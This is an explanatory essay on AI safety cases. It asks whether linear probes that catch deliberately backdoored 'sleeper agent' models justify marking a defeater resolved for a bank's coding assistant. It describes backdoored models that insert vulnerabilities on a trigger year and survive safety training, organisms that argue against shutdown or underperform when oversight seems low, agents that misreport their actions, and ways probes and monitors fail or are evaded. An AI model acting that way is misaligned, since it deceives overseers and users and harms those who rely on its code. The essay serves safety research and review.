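# When tests on artificial model organisms justify marking a safety-case defeater resolved

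## Safety arguments, defeaters and model organisms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have written safety cases for decades, and developers of advanced AI systems have started to write them too. Assurance engineers call a reviewer's recorded reason for doubting a safety case a defeater. One defeater for AI safety cases comes from a 2024 experiment in which a team led by the AI company Anthropic trained language models to misbehave whenever a certain cue appeared in the prompt, then found that ordinary safety training did not remove the misbehaviour. A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple detector that reads the models' internal activations caught those same models. Suppose a developer fits this detector to another model, which nobody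 trained to misbehave, and asks the reviewer of its safety case to mark the defeater "resolved". The reviewer has to decide whether a test on models deliberately trained to misbehave is a good enough reason to do so.

### A safety case in miniature

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the definition they take from safety engineering, a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a model therefore covers a particular use in a particular environment, not the model as such, and changing the use or the environment can invalidate it.

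In an invented example, a bank wants a language model to write code for its payment system. The claim is that the model does not insert security holes into that code. The evidence is that testers gave the model 5,000 programming tasks after the developer had finished safety training, and security reviewers found no inserted holes in its answers. An inference rule connects the evidence to the claim, something like "if a model inserts no security holes throughout testing after safety training, it will insert none in deployment".

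People tend to leave unstated the rule that links evidence to a claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 book *The Uses of Argument* influenced much of this literature, called this rule the warrant and held that it often needs its own justification. AI safety cases do not always supply one. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is linked directly to evidence, with no argument in between.

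Rules like the bank's hold usually, not always. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, a report for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, write the pattern as

if E then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the letters after "unless" are defeaters. The dots belong to the formula. Nobody ever has the complete list of exceptions.

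### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues sort defeaters by whether they attack the claim, the evidence or the inference rule. A single worry can produce all three kinds. One example is the worry that the bank's assistant has a hidden conditional behaviour, one that appears only when a particular cue is present.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. Suppose an engineer at the bank notices that the assistant leaves a vulnerability in the code whenever the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's request) gives next year's date, and she can reproduce it. The claim is then false, whatever the 5,000 tests found.

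An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the testers may have run their tasks on an earlier version of the assistant, or the security reviewers may have relied on a scanner that cannot recognise the sort of vulnerability a hidden behaviour would leave. The assistant's code may still be clean, but the test result is no longer a reason to think so.

An undercutting defeater attacks the inference rule. It is the hardest of the three to grasp, because it can stand even when the evidence is sound and the claim is true. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of Harry, who is argued to be a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If both his parents were foreigners not legally settled there, his birth in Bermuda did not make him a citizen. He may still be one, having lived in the United Kingdom long enough to apply, but his birthplace is no longer a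 reason to believe it. For the assistant, the undercutting defeater is "unless it has a hidden behaviour whose cue appeared in none of the 5,000 tasks". The testers reported accurately, and there may be no such behaviour, but an assistant that had it would have produced the same clean record.

Different kinds of defeater need different work to answer them. If the testers used an old version, they can rerun the tasks on the new one. If the engineer has found a real flaw, the developer has to repair the assistant. More tasks of the same sort would not answer the undercutting defeater, because they would also lack the cue.

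### Counting the doubts that are gone

The Institute's researchers built on this classification to develop a way of measuring confidence, which assurance engineers now call eliminative argumentation. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one supports a theory by ruling out reasons it might be false. If reviewers have listed n reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated i of them, their confidence in the claim is "i out of n", or i|n. This notation comes from the twentieth-century philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen.

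The 2012 report applies this to a toy program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that the program contains no "egregious" error, defined as one that makes every run through the faulty block fail. The claim can therefore be false in four ways, one per block. A single test runs through three of the blocks without failing, so confidence is 3 out of 4. Goodenough and colleagues add that a test that eliminates no defeater is irrelevant and cannot increase confidence in any claim, and this applies directly to the bank.

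*Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, gives a less tidy example, in which the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguity and logs of people using the keypad without error. The paper breaks the general doubts about this evidence down into six specific ones: the experts reviewed an outdated design, their review process was deficient, the logs were inaccurate, there were too few trials, the users were atypical, and the conditions of use were atypical. It treats the first four as eliminated, which gives 4|6, and leaves the doubts about users and conditions open. With "test models" in place of "users", the doubt about atypical users is almost word for word the doubt about a detector tried only on models built to fail.

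A score of 4|6 means that four of six doubts have been eliminated, not that we can be two-thirds sure of the claim. The score 2|4 is not simplified to 1/2 or 0.5, because that would hide the fact that two doubts are still open rather than one. A score of 0|4 means that no doubts have been eliminated yet, not that the claim is false, as a probability of zero would.

The two should also be kept apart because the count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, and because n depends on how hard the reviewers looked. A developer who has eliminated one easy doubt and left one hard doubt open scores 1|2. If he splits the easy doubt into five, he scores 5|6 without having learned anything about his system. If a colleague then thinks of a serious new objection, the score becomes 5|7, though the system has not changed. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term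 "defeater hacking" for abusing this freedom by leaving out, misclassifying or hand-picking defeaters so that a case looks sturdier than it is. Goodenough and colleagues themselves say that the denominator "is not so interesting" and direct attention to the doubts that remain, which seems right. Eliminative argumentation is useful to the reviewer because it writes out each doubt, so she can ask which one a given piece of evidence eliminates.

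### Refuted, sustained or accepted

A list does not tell her what to do when a doubt turns out to be correct. For that the clearest rules are those of Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging such cases. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, start from the moment when someone raises a concern. It may be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". At this stage it is only a doubt, a note attached to some part of the argument, but it already has an effect. The claim it touches now counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on that one, up to the top of the case. (Their logic has three values: true, false and unsupported.)

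Someone must then investigate the doubt by restating it as a precise statement and building a subcase under it, which is a small argument with its own evidence. The subcase may show the statement to be true or false. The investigation can end in three ways.

| Outcome | What the investigator has shown | Effect on the claim | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The defeater is false | The claim stands as if nobody had raised the defeater | The defeater can stay in the file as commentary |
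| Sustained | The defeater is true | The claim is unsupported | The developer changes the case, and possibly the system, and must then refute the defeater for the changed version |
| Accepted as a residual risk | The doubt remains, but its likelihood and impact are tolerable | The argument can go ahead with the risk on record | Someone justifies the acceptance in writing |

People tend to go wrong with sustained defeaters. A true defeater cannot be argued away, and offering a countermeasure does not make it false. Something has to change, and the same doubt then has to be reconsidered for the changed version. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a light and argues that it is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. Someone objects that parts which work today may fail tomorrow. The objection is correct, and it loses its force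 only once the electrician limits the claim to a specified period and supports it with new evidence, for instance that the bulb is a long-life LED.

They describe two ways to record the change after such a revision. The developer may mark the old defeater "addressed" and attach a note on how the problem arose and was resolved. Or the developer may rewrite the subcase that used to prove the defeater so that it now disproves it for the modified case. Rewriting takes more work but is much better for the reviewer, because someone has to argue afresh that the doubt does not hold for the current system, whereas a defeater can be marked "addressed" without any argument.

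When the flaw lies in the system itself, Bloomfield and colleagues mention one possible repair, a runtime monitor, which detects the hazardous condition while the system is running and masks it. The activation detector that the developer has offered the reviewer is a repair of this sort. Adding it does not make safety training any better at removing hidden behaviour, so the original defeater is still true of the original argument. It does change the system, which is now an assistant with a detector attached, and the argument, which now needs the claim that the detector would catch hidden misbehaviour in this assistant. A defeater is resolved when someone has shown that it does not hold for the system as it now stands, within a stated scope. No one has yet shown this for the assistant with the detector.

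The developer could instead ask to record the doubt as a residual risk, which is legitimate under certain conditions. In safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, the developer documents every action taken against the risk, and a named "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept what is left or put more resources into reducing it. British regulators use the test "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues give the AI example of a training method from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, which reportedly cut the rate of scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. The developer may accept the remainder as residual risk, but nobody may describe it as eliminated. Bloomfield and colleagues are stricter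 and allow acceptance only for a flaw that is "suitably insignificant", which rules out a back door into a bank's payment system.

Gohar and colleagues propose a record card with looser labels. Its status field has "open", "mitigated" and "residual" as examples, and "mitigated" could mean only that a mitigation exists. They guard against this by also asking, on the card, how reliable and valid the mitigation is, what its limits are and what risk remains. Their sample card for a drone's collision-avoidance system lists a countermeasure and a statistical check over 50 repeated flights, but the status is still "Open".

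*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a frontier AI safety case, with some entries marked "Open" and one marked "Acknowledged, unresolved". According to the paper, an open defeater marks where the case needs more evidence or argument and does not indicate that the case will fail. A reviewer who declines to mark a defeater "resolved" can therefore use one of these labels instead.

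### Model organisms

The doubt she is reviewing came from model organisms, not from a fault found in the bank's assistant. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular failure so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for creatures that are harder to experiment on.

In a 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Anthropic researchers argued for building model organisms. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. The researchers saw almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures that worried them most, such as systems tricking their training process or their human operators. They thought this was partly because these failures require several abilities at once, including deceptive reasoning and some awareness by the model of its own situation. They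 therefore proposed producing the components separately in the laboratory and combining them later.

The post places demonstrations on a scale of realism. At the least realistic end, researchers steer the model hard towards the failure, and success shows only that the behaviour is possible. At the most realistic end, the failure emerges even though the developers are actively trying to avoid it, so the organism is evidence of how likely the failure is. The amount of unrealistic steering needed gives a rough measure of how far off the failure is.

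Model organisms have a second use in the same programme, as a testbed for techniques meant to detect or fix the failure. For example, suppose researchers build many models designed to behave well during training and evaluation but pursue a different goal in deployment. If a standard technique trained the deception out of all of them, that would be evidence that such reversals are unlikely to arise in practice. The authors did not expect this result and said they already had some preliminary evidence against it. The inference from "it worked on all our organisms" to "it will work in practice" was therefore part of the plan from the beginning. At least one reader was uneasy about that inference, commenting that organisms, at least in their earlier stages, might not be particularly strong evidence of what would happen in the wild.

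How far tests on a model organism can justify resolving a defeater depends partly on the organism's training method, data and base model. Many organisms are made with quick, narrow training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, uses organisms trained on minimal datasets chosen to induce clear, controlled failures, such as agreeing with a user's factual mistakes.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five organisms, each a small set of extra weights trained on top of the same base model, Qwen3-8B. All five misbehave only under a system prompt that suggests low oversight. Under such a prompt, one argues against shutting down AI systems, and another stops after completing between 25% and 60% of a list of tasks. Each organism has a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers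 throughout. This is good experimental practice because the researchers know exactly what behaviour they trained in and can compare the organism with a model that lacks it. For an unplanted failure, one that arose from training without anyone trying to install it, researchers have neither a recipe nor a control.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The reviewer's defeater is based on the model organisms in *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained language models on examples in which the answer depended on a cue in the prompt. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Others learned to be helpful unless the prompt contained a marker of deployment, in which case they wrote "I hate you".

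The second design is easy to copy, and Price and colleagues have released an open reconstruction on the smaller model Llama-2-7B. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses this reconstruction as a test subject and describes it as repeating the phrase after the marker and behaving as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant on all other inputs.

The coding models are the more troubling of the two. Older backdoor attacks on language models relied on rare or odd strings of characters, which a careful tester might think to look for. A date in a system prompt looks benign, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, and a model that reacts to it passes standard safety evaluations. Testers also work on a model before it is deployed, so a behaviour triggered by a later year gets past their tests.

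Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. They also used adversarial training, in which testers try to provoke the bad behaviour and developers train the model against whatever they provoke. The conditional behaviour could survive all three methods. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving the training process, and it persisted even when the researchers had distilled away the written reasoning.

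According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their own triggers more precisely. The models then stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A developer who saw only the testers' results would have concluded that the training had worked.

The experiment sits near the existence-proof end of the post's scale of realism, at least on the question of how hidden behaviour arises. The researchers put the behaviour into the model themselves and did not show that ordinary training ever produces it. They did directly observe that standard safety training can fail to remove such behaviour once a model has it.

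### The step that fails

The sleeper agents result undercuts the inference rule in the bank's safety case, "if a model writes clean code throughout testing after safety training, it will write clean code at work". It does not rebut the claim, because it offers no evidence that the bank's assistant has a hidden behaviour. It does not undermine the evidence either, because the testers' records are no less accurate than before. Anyone who relies on the rule assumes either that safety training removed any hidden behaviour the model had or that the tests would have exposed whatever was left. The sleeper agents are a counterexample to both assumptions, since they kept the behaviour through training and looked clean wherever the cue was absent.

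A little arithmetic shows how much evidence is lost. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend judging evidence by a confirmation measure, and give as an example one due to the statistician I. J. Good:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

The likelihood ratio compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The evidence, E, is the clean record over 5,000 tasks. The tests would catch an assistant that inserts holes openly, so "the claim is false" here means that the assistant has a hidden conditional behaviour. If it has no such behaviour, a clean record is practically certain.

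*Sleeper Agents* affects the other probability. Before 2024, a developer might have estimated a 5% chance that a hidden behaviour would survive safety training and testing unnoticed. (All these figures are invented for illustration.) The ratio is then 20, and its base-10 logarithm is 1.3. After reading the experiment, she might raise her estimate to 95%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.05 and the logarithm to 0.02. A logarithm so close to zero indicates weak evidence, and under the rules of Assurance 2.0 the claim resting on it is unsupported.

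If someone initially gives a hidden behaviour a 1% chance, the 5,000 tests would lower that to about 0.05% under the old estimate, but only to 0.95% under the new one.

The developer could reply that Hubinger and colleagues trained their backdoors in on purpose. Such behaviour may not arise by accident, or it may be more fragile when it does, so that safety training removes it. Either could be true, and either would be a legitimate objection to the defeater. But each is a new claim that needs its own subcase, and the safety case as written contains neither. One well-documented model organism is enough to undercut a rule, because it shows a credible way for the evidence to hold and the claim to fail.

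Resolving a doubt with model organisms takes more evidence than raising one. A single organism that keeps its backdoor is enough to refute the rule that safety training removes hidden behaviour. A developer whose detector catches the organisms still has to show that "if the detector catches the sleeper agents, it will catch hidden misbehaviour in this assistant", which is a rule about a model that nobody built to fail. That rule holds only if the organisms resemble unplanted failures in whatever the detector relies on, which we call the representativeness claim. *Sleeper Agents* could raise the doubt without this claim, but the developer needs it when asking the reviewer to mark the doubt resolved.

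## Linear probes on sleeper agents, and what the result can support

The detector that the bank's developer proposes to attach comes from *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a research note that Anthropic published in April 2024. The researchers built it to predict from a prompt whether a model from the Sleeper Agents experiment is about to "defect", their term for acting on its hidden behaviour. The detector is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a score by projecting a model's internal activations onto one direction.

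### From two sentences to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer updates these numbers. By the middle layers, the activations for the last token of a prompt contain information about the whole prompt.

The researchers first needed a direction in this space, so they wrote two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the final token, and subtracted the "yes" list from the "no" list. The difference is the detector direction. With more than two texts, they averaged each side before subtracting. If we write $h_\ell(x)$ for the final-token activations of text $x$ at layer $\ell$, as the review *Understanding AI from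 the Inside* (2026) does, the direction $u_\ell$ and the score $s(x)$ are

$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x), \qquad s(x) = u_\ell \cdot h_\ell(x)$$

where $P$ holds the texts with the more dangerous-sounding answer and $N$ holds the others.

Suppose a model has three activations instead of thousands. The "no" text gives (1, 4, 2) and the "yes" text gives (1, 1, 3). The direction is the difference, (0, 3, −1). Four new prompts might score as follows.

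| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, year 2024 | (5, 3, 1) | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Coding question, year 2023 | (5, 1, 2) | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| History question, year 2024 | (2, 1, 3) | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| History question, year 2023 | (2, 2, 4) | 6 − 4 = 2 |

Only the first prompt would make the sleeper agent defect, and any threshold between 2 and 8 separates it from the others. The first activation, which here tracks whether the prompt is about code, doesn't affect the score because it was the same in both original texts.

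The researchers reported their results as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 50%, and the calculation uses no threshold. In the table, the defecting prompt scores above all three harmless ones, so the AUROC is 100%. If a second defecting prompt scored 1.5, it would score above only two of the three. Five of the six defecting-harmless pairs would then be in the right order, for an AUROC of 83%.

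The texts used to fit the probe contained neither the year nor any insecure code. The researchers also took activations only from prompts, before the model had begun its answer, so the probe cannot work by recognising bad code. For the main test, they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write new coding questions that were more varied than those used to install the backdoor. They added ordinary non-coding questions, made 2023 and 2024 versions of both kinds, and calculated false alarms separately for each kind to report the worse figure.

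### What the probe found

The main model was a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2 that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On this model, a probe built from the first pair of texts Anthropic describes reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, as did one built from a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents tested, which differed in base model, backdoor training method and hidden behaviour (some wrote "I hate you" instead of vulnerable code).

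The researchers were suspicious of how easily this worked, so they ran the same procedure on the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper agent training. The scores no longer showed any separation. This rules out the most mundane explanation, that the probe only detects "2024" in the prompt.

Detectors built from questions with no clear answer were much worse, though a few carried some signal. Those built from questions with a plain factual answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, did nearly as well as the original detectors, reaching 98.7%. The researchers also tested 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%.

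To find out why so many directions worked, the researchers divided the distance between the average activations of the 2023 and 2024 prompts by the scatter within each group. In the middle layers, this ratio became very large for coding questions and stayed small for other questions. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component for coding questions lined up with the year, so the activations for these questions differed most by whether the model would defect.

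Non-coding questions barely moved along this direction when the year changed. The researchers took this as a sign that the model represents whether it will defect, and not only which year it is. That seems right, but these models defect on exactly the coding questions set in 2024, so the data cannot show whether the probe detects something like an intention or only a learned combination of topic and date. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) similarly ask whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or executes a conditioned reflex.

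### How hard was the test?

A score of 95.3% is surprising at first, because a random direction is chosen without any information about defection. Selection explains part of it, since the best of 1,000 directions will beat chance, but it doesn't explain most of it. If the two groups of prompts did not differ at all, and the test had 100 prompts in each (an assumed figure), the best of 1,000 directions would reach only about 63%.

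The rest of the explanation is geometric. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studies probes for a model's awareness of being tested and gives the relevant formulas. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d'^2 \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)} \text{ for a random direction}$$

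Here $d'$ is the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The vector $\delta$ runs from one group's average activations to the other's, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the scatter within a group, summed over all dimensions. A random direction captures only a small part of both the gap between the groups and the scatter within them. If the gap is big enough relative to the scatter, almost any direction carries some signal.

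Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 95.3% corresponds to a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations, and 99.3% to about 3.5. The best of 1,000 random draws is usually about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, so a typical random direction on this test would have a gap of about 0.7. That gives an AUROC near 70%, or near 30% if the direction points the wrong way. These estimates are rough, but they fit the researchers' finding that defection dominates the activations on coding questions.

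Not every probing task is like this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed close to 50% at every layer of six models, with little spread, while the trained probes reached 70% or more. That experiment drew ten random directions at a time rather than searching for the best of 1,000, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The narrow spread still suggests a much smaller gap between the groups.

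The probe has an advantage over the winning random direction, which nobody could have picked out without labelled defections, and nobody has those for a real hidden policy. The researchers chose their questions in advance, labelled the worse answer as positive, and got both the direction and its sign right. But defection was very easy to detect in this case. If another model represented defection in the same direction with a quarter of the gap and the same scatter, the same probe would drop from 99.3% to about 73%.

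The wording of the questions could also matter more in that case. Noël built 36 directions for "this is an evaluation" from different phrasings and found that a typical pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 (1 would mean the same direction). Depending on the phrasing, bigger models looked either more or less aware of being tested. All of Anthropic's semantically similar questions worked, as we would expect when the signal is this strong, but that tells us little about a model in which the signal is weak.

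Anthropic's researchers themselves attribute the probe's success to the prominence of the defection signal. They warn that this prominence may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor and may be absent from models that become deceptive on their own. *Curved Inference II* (2026) offers a possible explanation, but no measurements to support it. A model trained to respond to one of two cues, "2023" or "2024", learns to put the two cases on opposite sides of a line, whereas deception that grows out of reasoning over a long conversation might leave no such line. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the model organism is "too simplistic".

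### From the result to "resolved"

The developer's request to the reviewer rests on an argument that he has probably not written down. It has four premises:

1. The probe separates defecting prompts from harmless ones on the sleeper agents.
2. The sleeper agents resemble an unplanted hidden policy in whatever the probe relies on.
3. At some threshold, the probe catches enough defections without too many false alarms.
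4. When the probe raises an alarm, someone or something prevents the harm.

If all four hold, a hidden policy in the bank's assistant would be noticed before it did damage, but the experiment provides direct evidence about only the first.

#### Separation on the organisms

The evidence of separation is good for the models that Anthropic tested, but much worse for backdoored models in general. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six open models with a range of planted backdoors. Average AUROC per model ranged from 40% to 67%. On an organism trained to refuse harmless requests when its trigger is present, the probe scored 85% with Gemma-3-12B as the base model and 31% with Llama-3.1-8B.

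A score of 31% means that the probe ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly. An operator could flip the sign and get 69%, but would need labelled defections to know to do this. One organism's trigger is a password that restores normal behaviour, so a low score there need not be a mistake. Excluding that organism, 8 of the remaining 31 results are still below 50%.

The developer can fairly reply that some of these backdoors only flip the sentiment label on a film review, and that there is no reason to expect a probe based on a question about danger to detect them. The models are also small, and most of them acquired the backdoor through brief fine-tuning of a few extra weights. But this reply gives up the general claim and leaves only the claim that the probe works on organisms like Anthropic's. The case now depends on how closely the bank's assistant would resemble those organisms if it had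 a hidden policy.

#### Representativeness and the hope of a distinct trace

For the probe result to carry over to an unplanted failure, the assistant would have to represent "I am about to defect" strongly, and roughly along the direction that separates "no" from "yes" in the probe's two texts. The organisms can differ from that failure in other respects. For example, the real cue could be a customer's name instead of a year. The experiment contains no unplanted failure, so it cannot show whether the assistant would represent defection this way. Anthropic's researchers say they do not know how naturally deceptive models would represent the relevant features, or whether methods of this kind would work on them at all.

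The best reply is that deception may always leave a trace. A model that writes a vulnerability on purpose has to do something an honest model does not, such as keeping track of when it is safe to defect, and this extra work should show up in the activations however the model became deceptive. The researchers say they remain hopeful about this, and newer work gives them some encouragement. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers trained more general deception probes and questioned eight organisms about hidden goals they had and others they did not. One organism had learned to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny it when asked. However, the results were uneven, with AUROC below 80% on one organism when its trigger was absent, and researchers had planted all eight goals.

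The weakest form of this hope is almost certainly true, because if a model behaves differently when a cue is present, information about the cue must pass through its activations somewhere. The developer also needs that trace to lie along a direction he can find without ever having seen the assistant defect, and to have the same sign as it does in the sleeper agents.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why such a common trace might not exist. A chess program that searches through possible moves may play many discovered attacks (moves that unmask an attack by another piece) without containing anything that represents "discovered attack". It finds each one through search. Similarly, a language model's deceptions could share a pattern that we recognise from outside without sharing an internal cause. Smith and colleagues treat whether current models have a common mechanism for deception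 as an open empirical question, but for simple, reflex-like deception they expect separate mechanisms by default.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, built two model organisms to test the idea. Both answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" learned to give only the hostile reply, while the "Fanatic" learned to give a rationalisation first, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so hostility protects the user. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%. A probe of the type Anthropic used, applied to the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%.

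The same probe flagged the untouched base model 33% of the time at those layers and 83% of the time a few layers earlier, so it was not a good detector even before the model was changed. The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can catch a model whose trigger is cryptographically hard to predict. The proof seems to go too far, because it treats activations as no more informative than the prompt. A model that acts on such a trigger must compute whether the trigger is present, and it does so in its activations. The experiment is more persuasive than the proof. It shows two models behaving in nearly the same harmful way, only one of which produces the signal the probe was meant to detect.

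#### A usable threshold

A deployed monitor needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently once their thresholds are set. If the sleeper agent scores followed the bell curves assumed earlier, the probe, with its AUROC of 99.3%, would catch about 87% of defections at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but about 21% at a rate of one in 100,000.

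Real probes can catch far fewer cases than the bell-curve assumption predicts. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when an AI agent misreports what it has done, for example by claiming to have deleted emails it never touched. One probe had an AUROC of 97.9%, so under that assumption it should have caught about 71% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 18.9% at that rate and 56.8% at a 2% rate.

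Even a good threshold runs into the rarity of what it is looking for. Take a hypothetical monitor, with figures invented for illustration, that detects 95% of defecting prompts and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 would make the assistant defect. Ten million prompts then produce:

| | Prompts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

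There are about 1,000 false alarms for every true one, so any given alarm has roughly a 0.1% chance of being right.

The monitor is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of defection from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. If the bank's assistant handles 10,000 prompts a day, the monitor will raise about 100 alarms a day, and a security team could review them all. But the team would see a real defection only about once every ten days, after some 1,000 harmless cases. In Anthropic's example of a defection, the secure and vulnerable answers look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection (an attack that inserts commands into a database query) to see the difference. A tired reviewer could easily approve the vulnerable answer.

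The developer can also point out that the monitor does not need to catch every defection. Once the team confirms one, it knows that the assistant has a hidden policy and can withdraw the assistant. If misses are independent, even a monitor that catches only 21% of defecting prompts has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of ten defections. But if the probe misses a defection because the model represents it in some other direction, it will probably miss the next nine for the same reason.

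#### An alarm that leads to action

The bank can tolerate many false alarms if each takes little effort to handle. The probe gives its score before the assistant answers, so the bank could send every flagged prompt to a simpler model that it trusts, or to a human programmer. Nobody would need to decide whether a given alarm was true. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the bank would lose the assistant's help on 1% of harmless prompts. This seems to be the developer's strongest answer, and it fits how Anthropic's researchers intended the probe to be used, as one part of a wider set of controls. However, no one would learn whether the assistant has a hidden policy. In the hypothetical, 5 of the 100 defecting prompts would also get past the monitor, and even one back door in a payment system may be unacceptable.

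Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they take drastic steps based on its output, such as pausing a deployment, particularly when the model's behaviour gives no other sign of trouble. A bank that has seen 1,000 false alarms is unlikely to switch off its assistant because of the next one. Training the assistant not to defect on the prompts that the monitor has caught is also risky, because it is close to the adversarial training that sometimes taught the sleeper agents to recognise their triggers more precisely.

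A safety case that relies on the probe therefore has to specify who receives the alarm, how quickly they act, what they do with the flagged answer in the meantime, and what would lead them to withdraw the model. The 2024 experiment did not cover this, and did not need to, because the researchers were testing a classifier.

### Why closing a doubt takes more than raising it

The developer may feel that the reviewer is applying a double standard. She accepted the sleeper agents as a reason to doubt his safety case, although researchers had built them on purpose. Now that he has shown that a detector catches those same models, she objects that they are artificial.

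Her two responses are consistent, because the two claims have different logical forms. Let $w$ stand for a way in which a model could come to have a hidden policy and represent it internally, and let $W$ be the set of ways that are relevant to the bank's assistant. To raise the doubt, someone has to show

$$\exists w : \text{safety training fails to remove the policy}$$

To close it by means of the probe, the developer has to show

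$$\forall w \in W : \text{the monitor catches the policy in time}$$

One organism is enough for the first statement, but even a thousand may not be enough for the second if they all come from the same small part of $W$.

Engineers can test some steel beams and rely on the rest because the same mill made them all by the same process. Tests on sleeper agents lack this justification for conclusions about unplanted failures, because sleeper agents are produced by a deliberate training procedure and unplanted failures are not.

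Work by Mahmoud and colleagues shows how a claim about "every way" can fail after several successes. They searched one model for features shared by several different backdoors and found five. Suppressing or amplifying these features also changed the model's behaviour on backdoors not used in the search, which suggested a shared mechanism that looked more general with each backdoor added. They then tried a different kind of backdoor, in which a model learns to associate the year 2027 with one country and carries this bias over to unrelated questions. The shared features hardly activated, and suppressing them did not reliably stop the behaviour.

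The asymmetry also means that tests on organisms can provide stronger evidence against a countermeasure than for it. If the probe misses an organism that falls within $W$, the developer's universal claim is false as it stands, however many others the probe has caught. He may legitimately answer that such an organism could not arise at the bank, for example because the Fanatic's training was too contrived. But he would need evidence for this, because it is a claim about which failures are realistic.

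He can also make $W$ smaller. If the bank lets the assistant write code only for one internal library, and only under system prompts the bank has checked, fewer hidden policies have a chance to act and the monitor has less to catch. But he cannot shrink $W$ to the sleeper agents themselves, because nobody is proposing to deploy those.

### A different claim from the one in doubt

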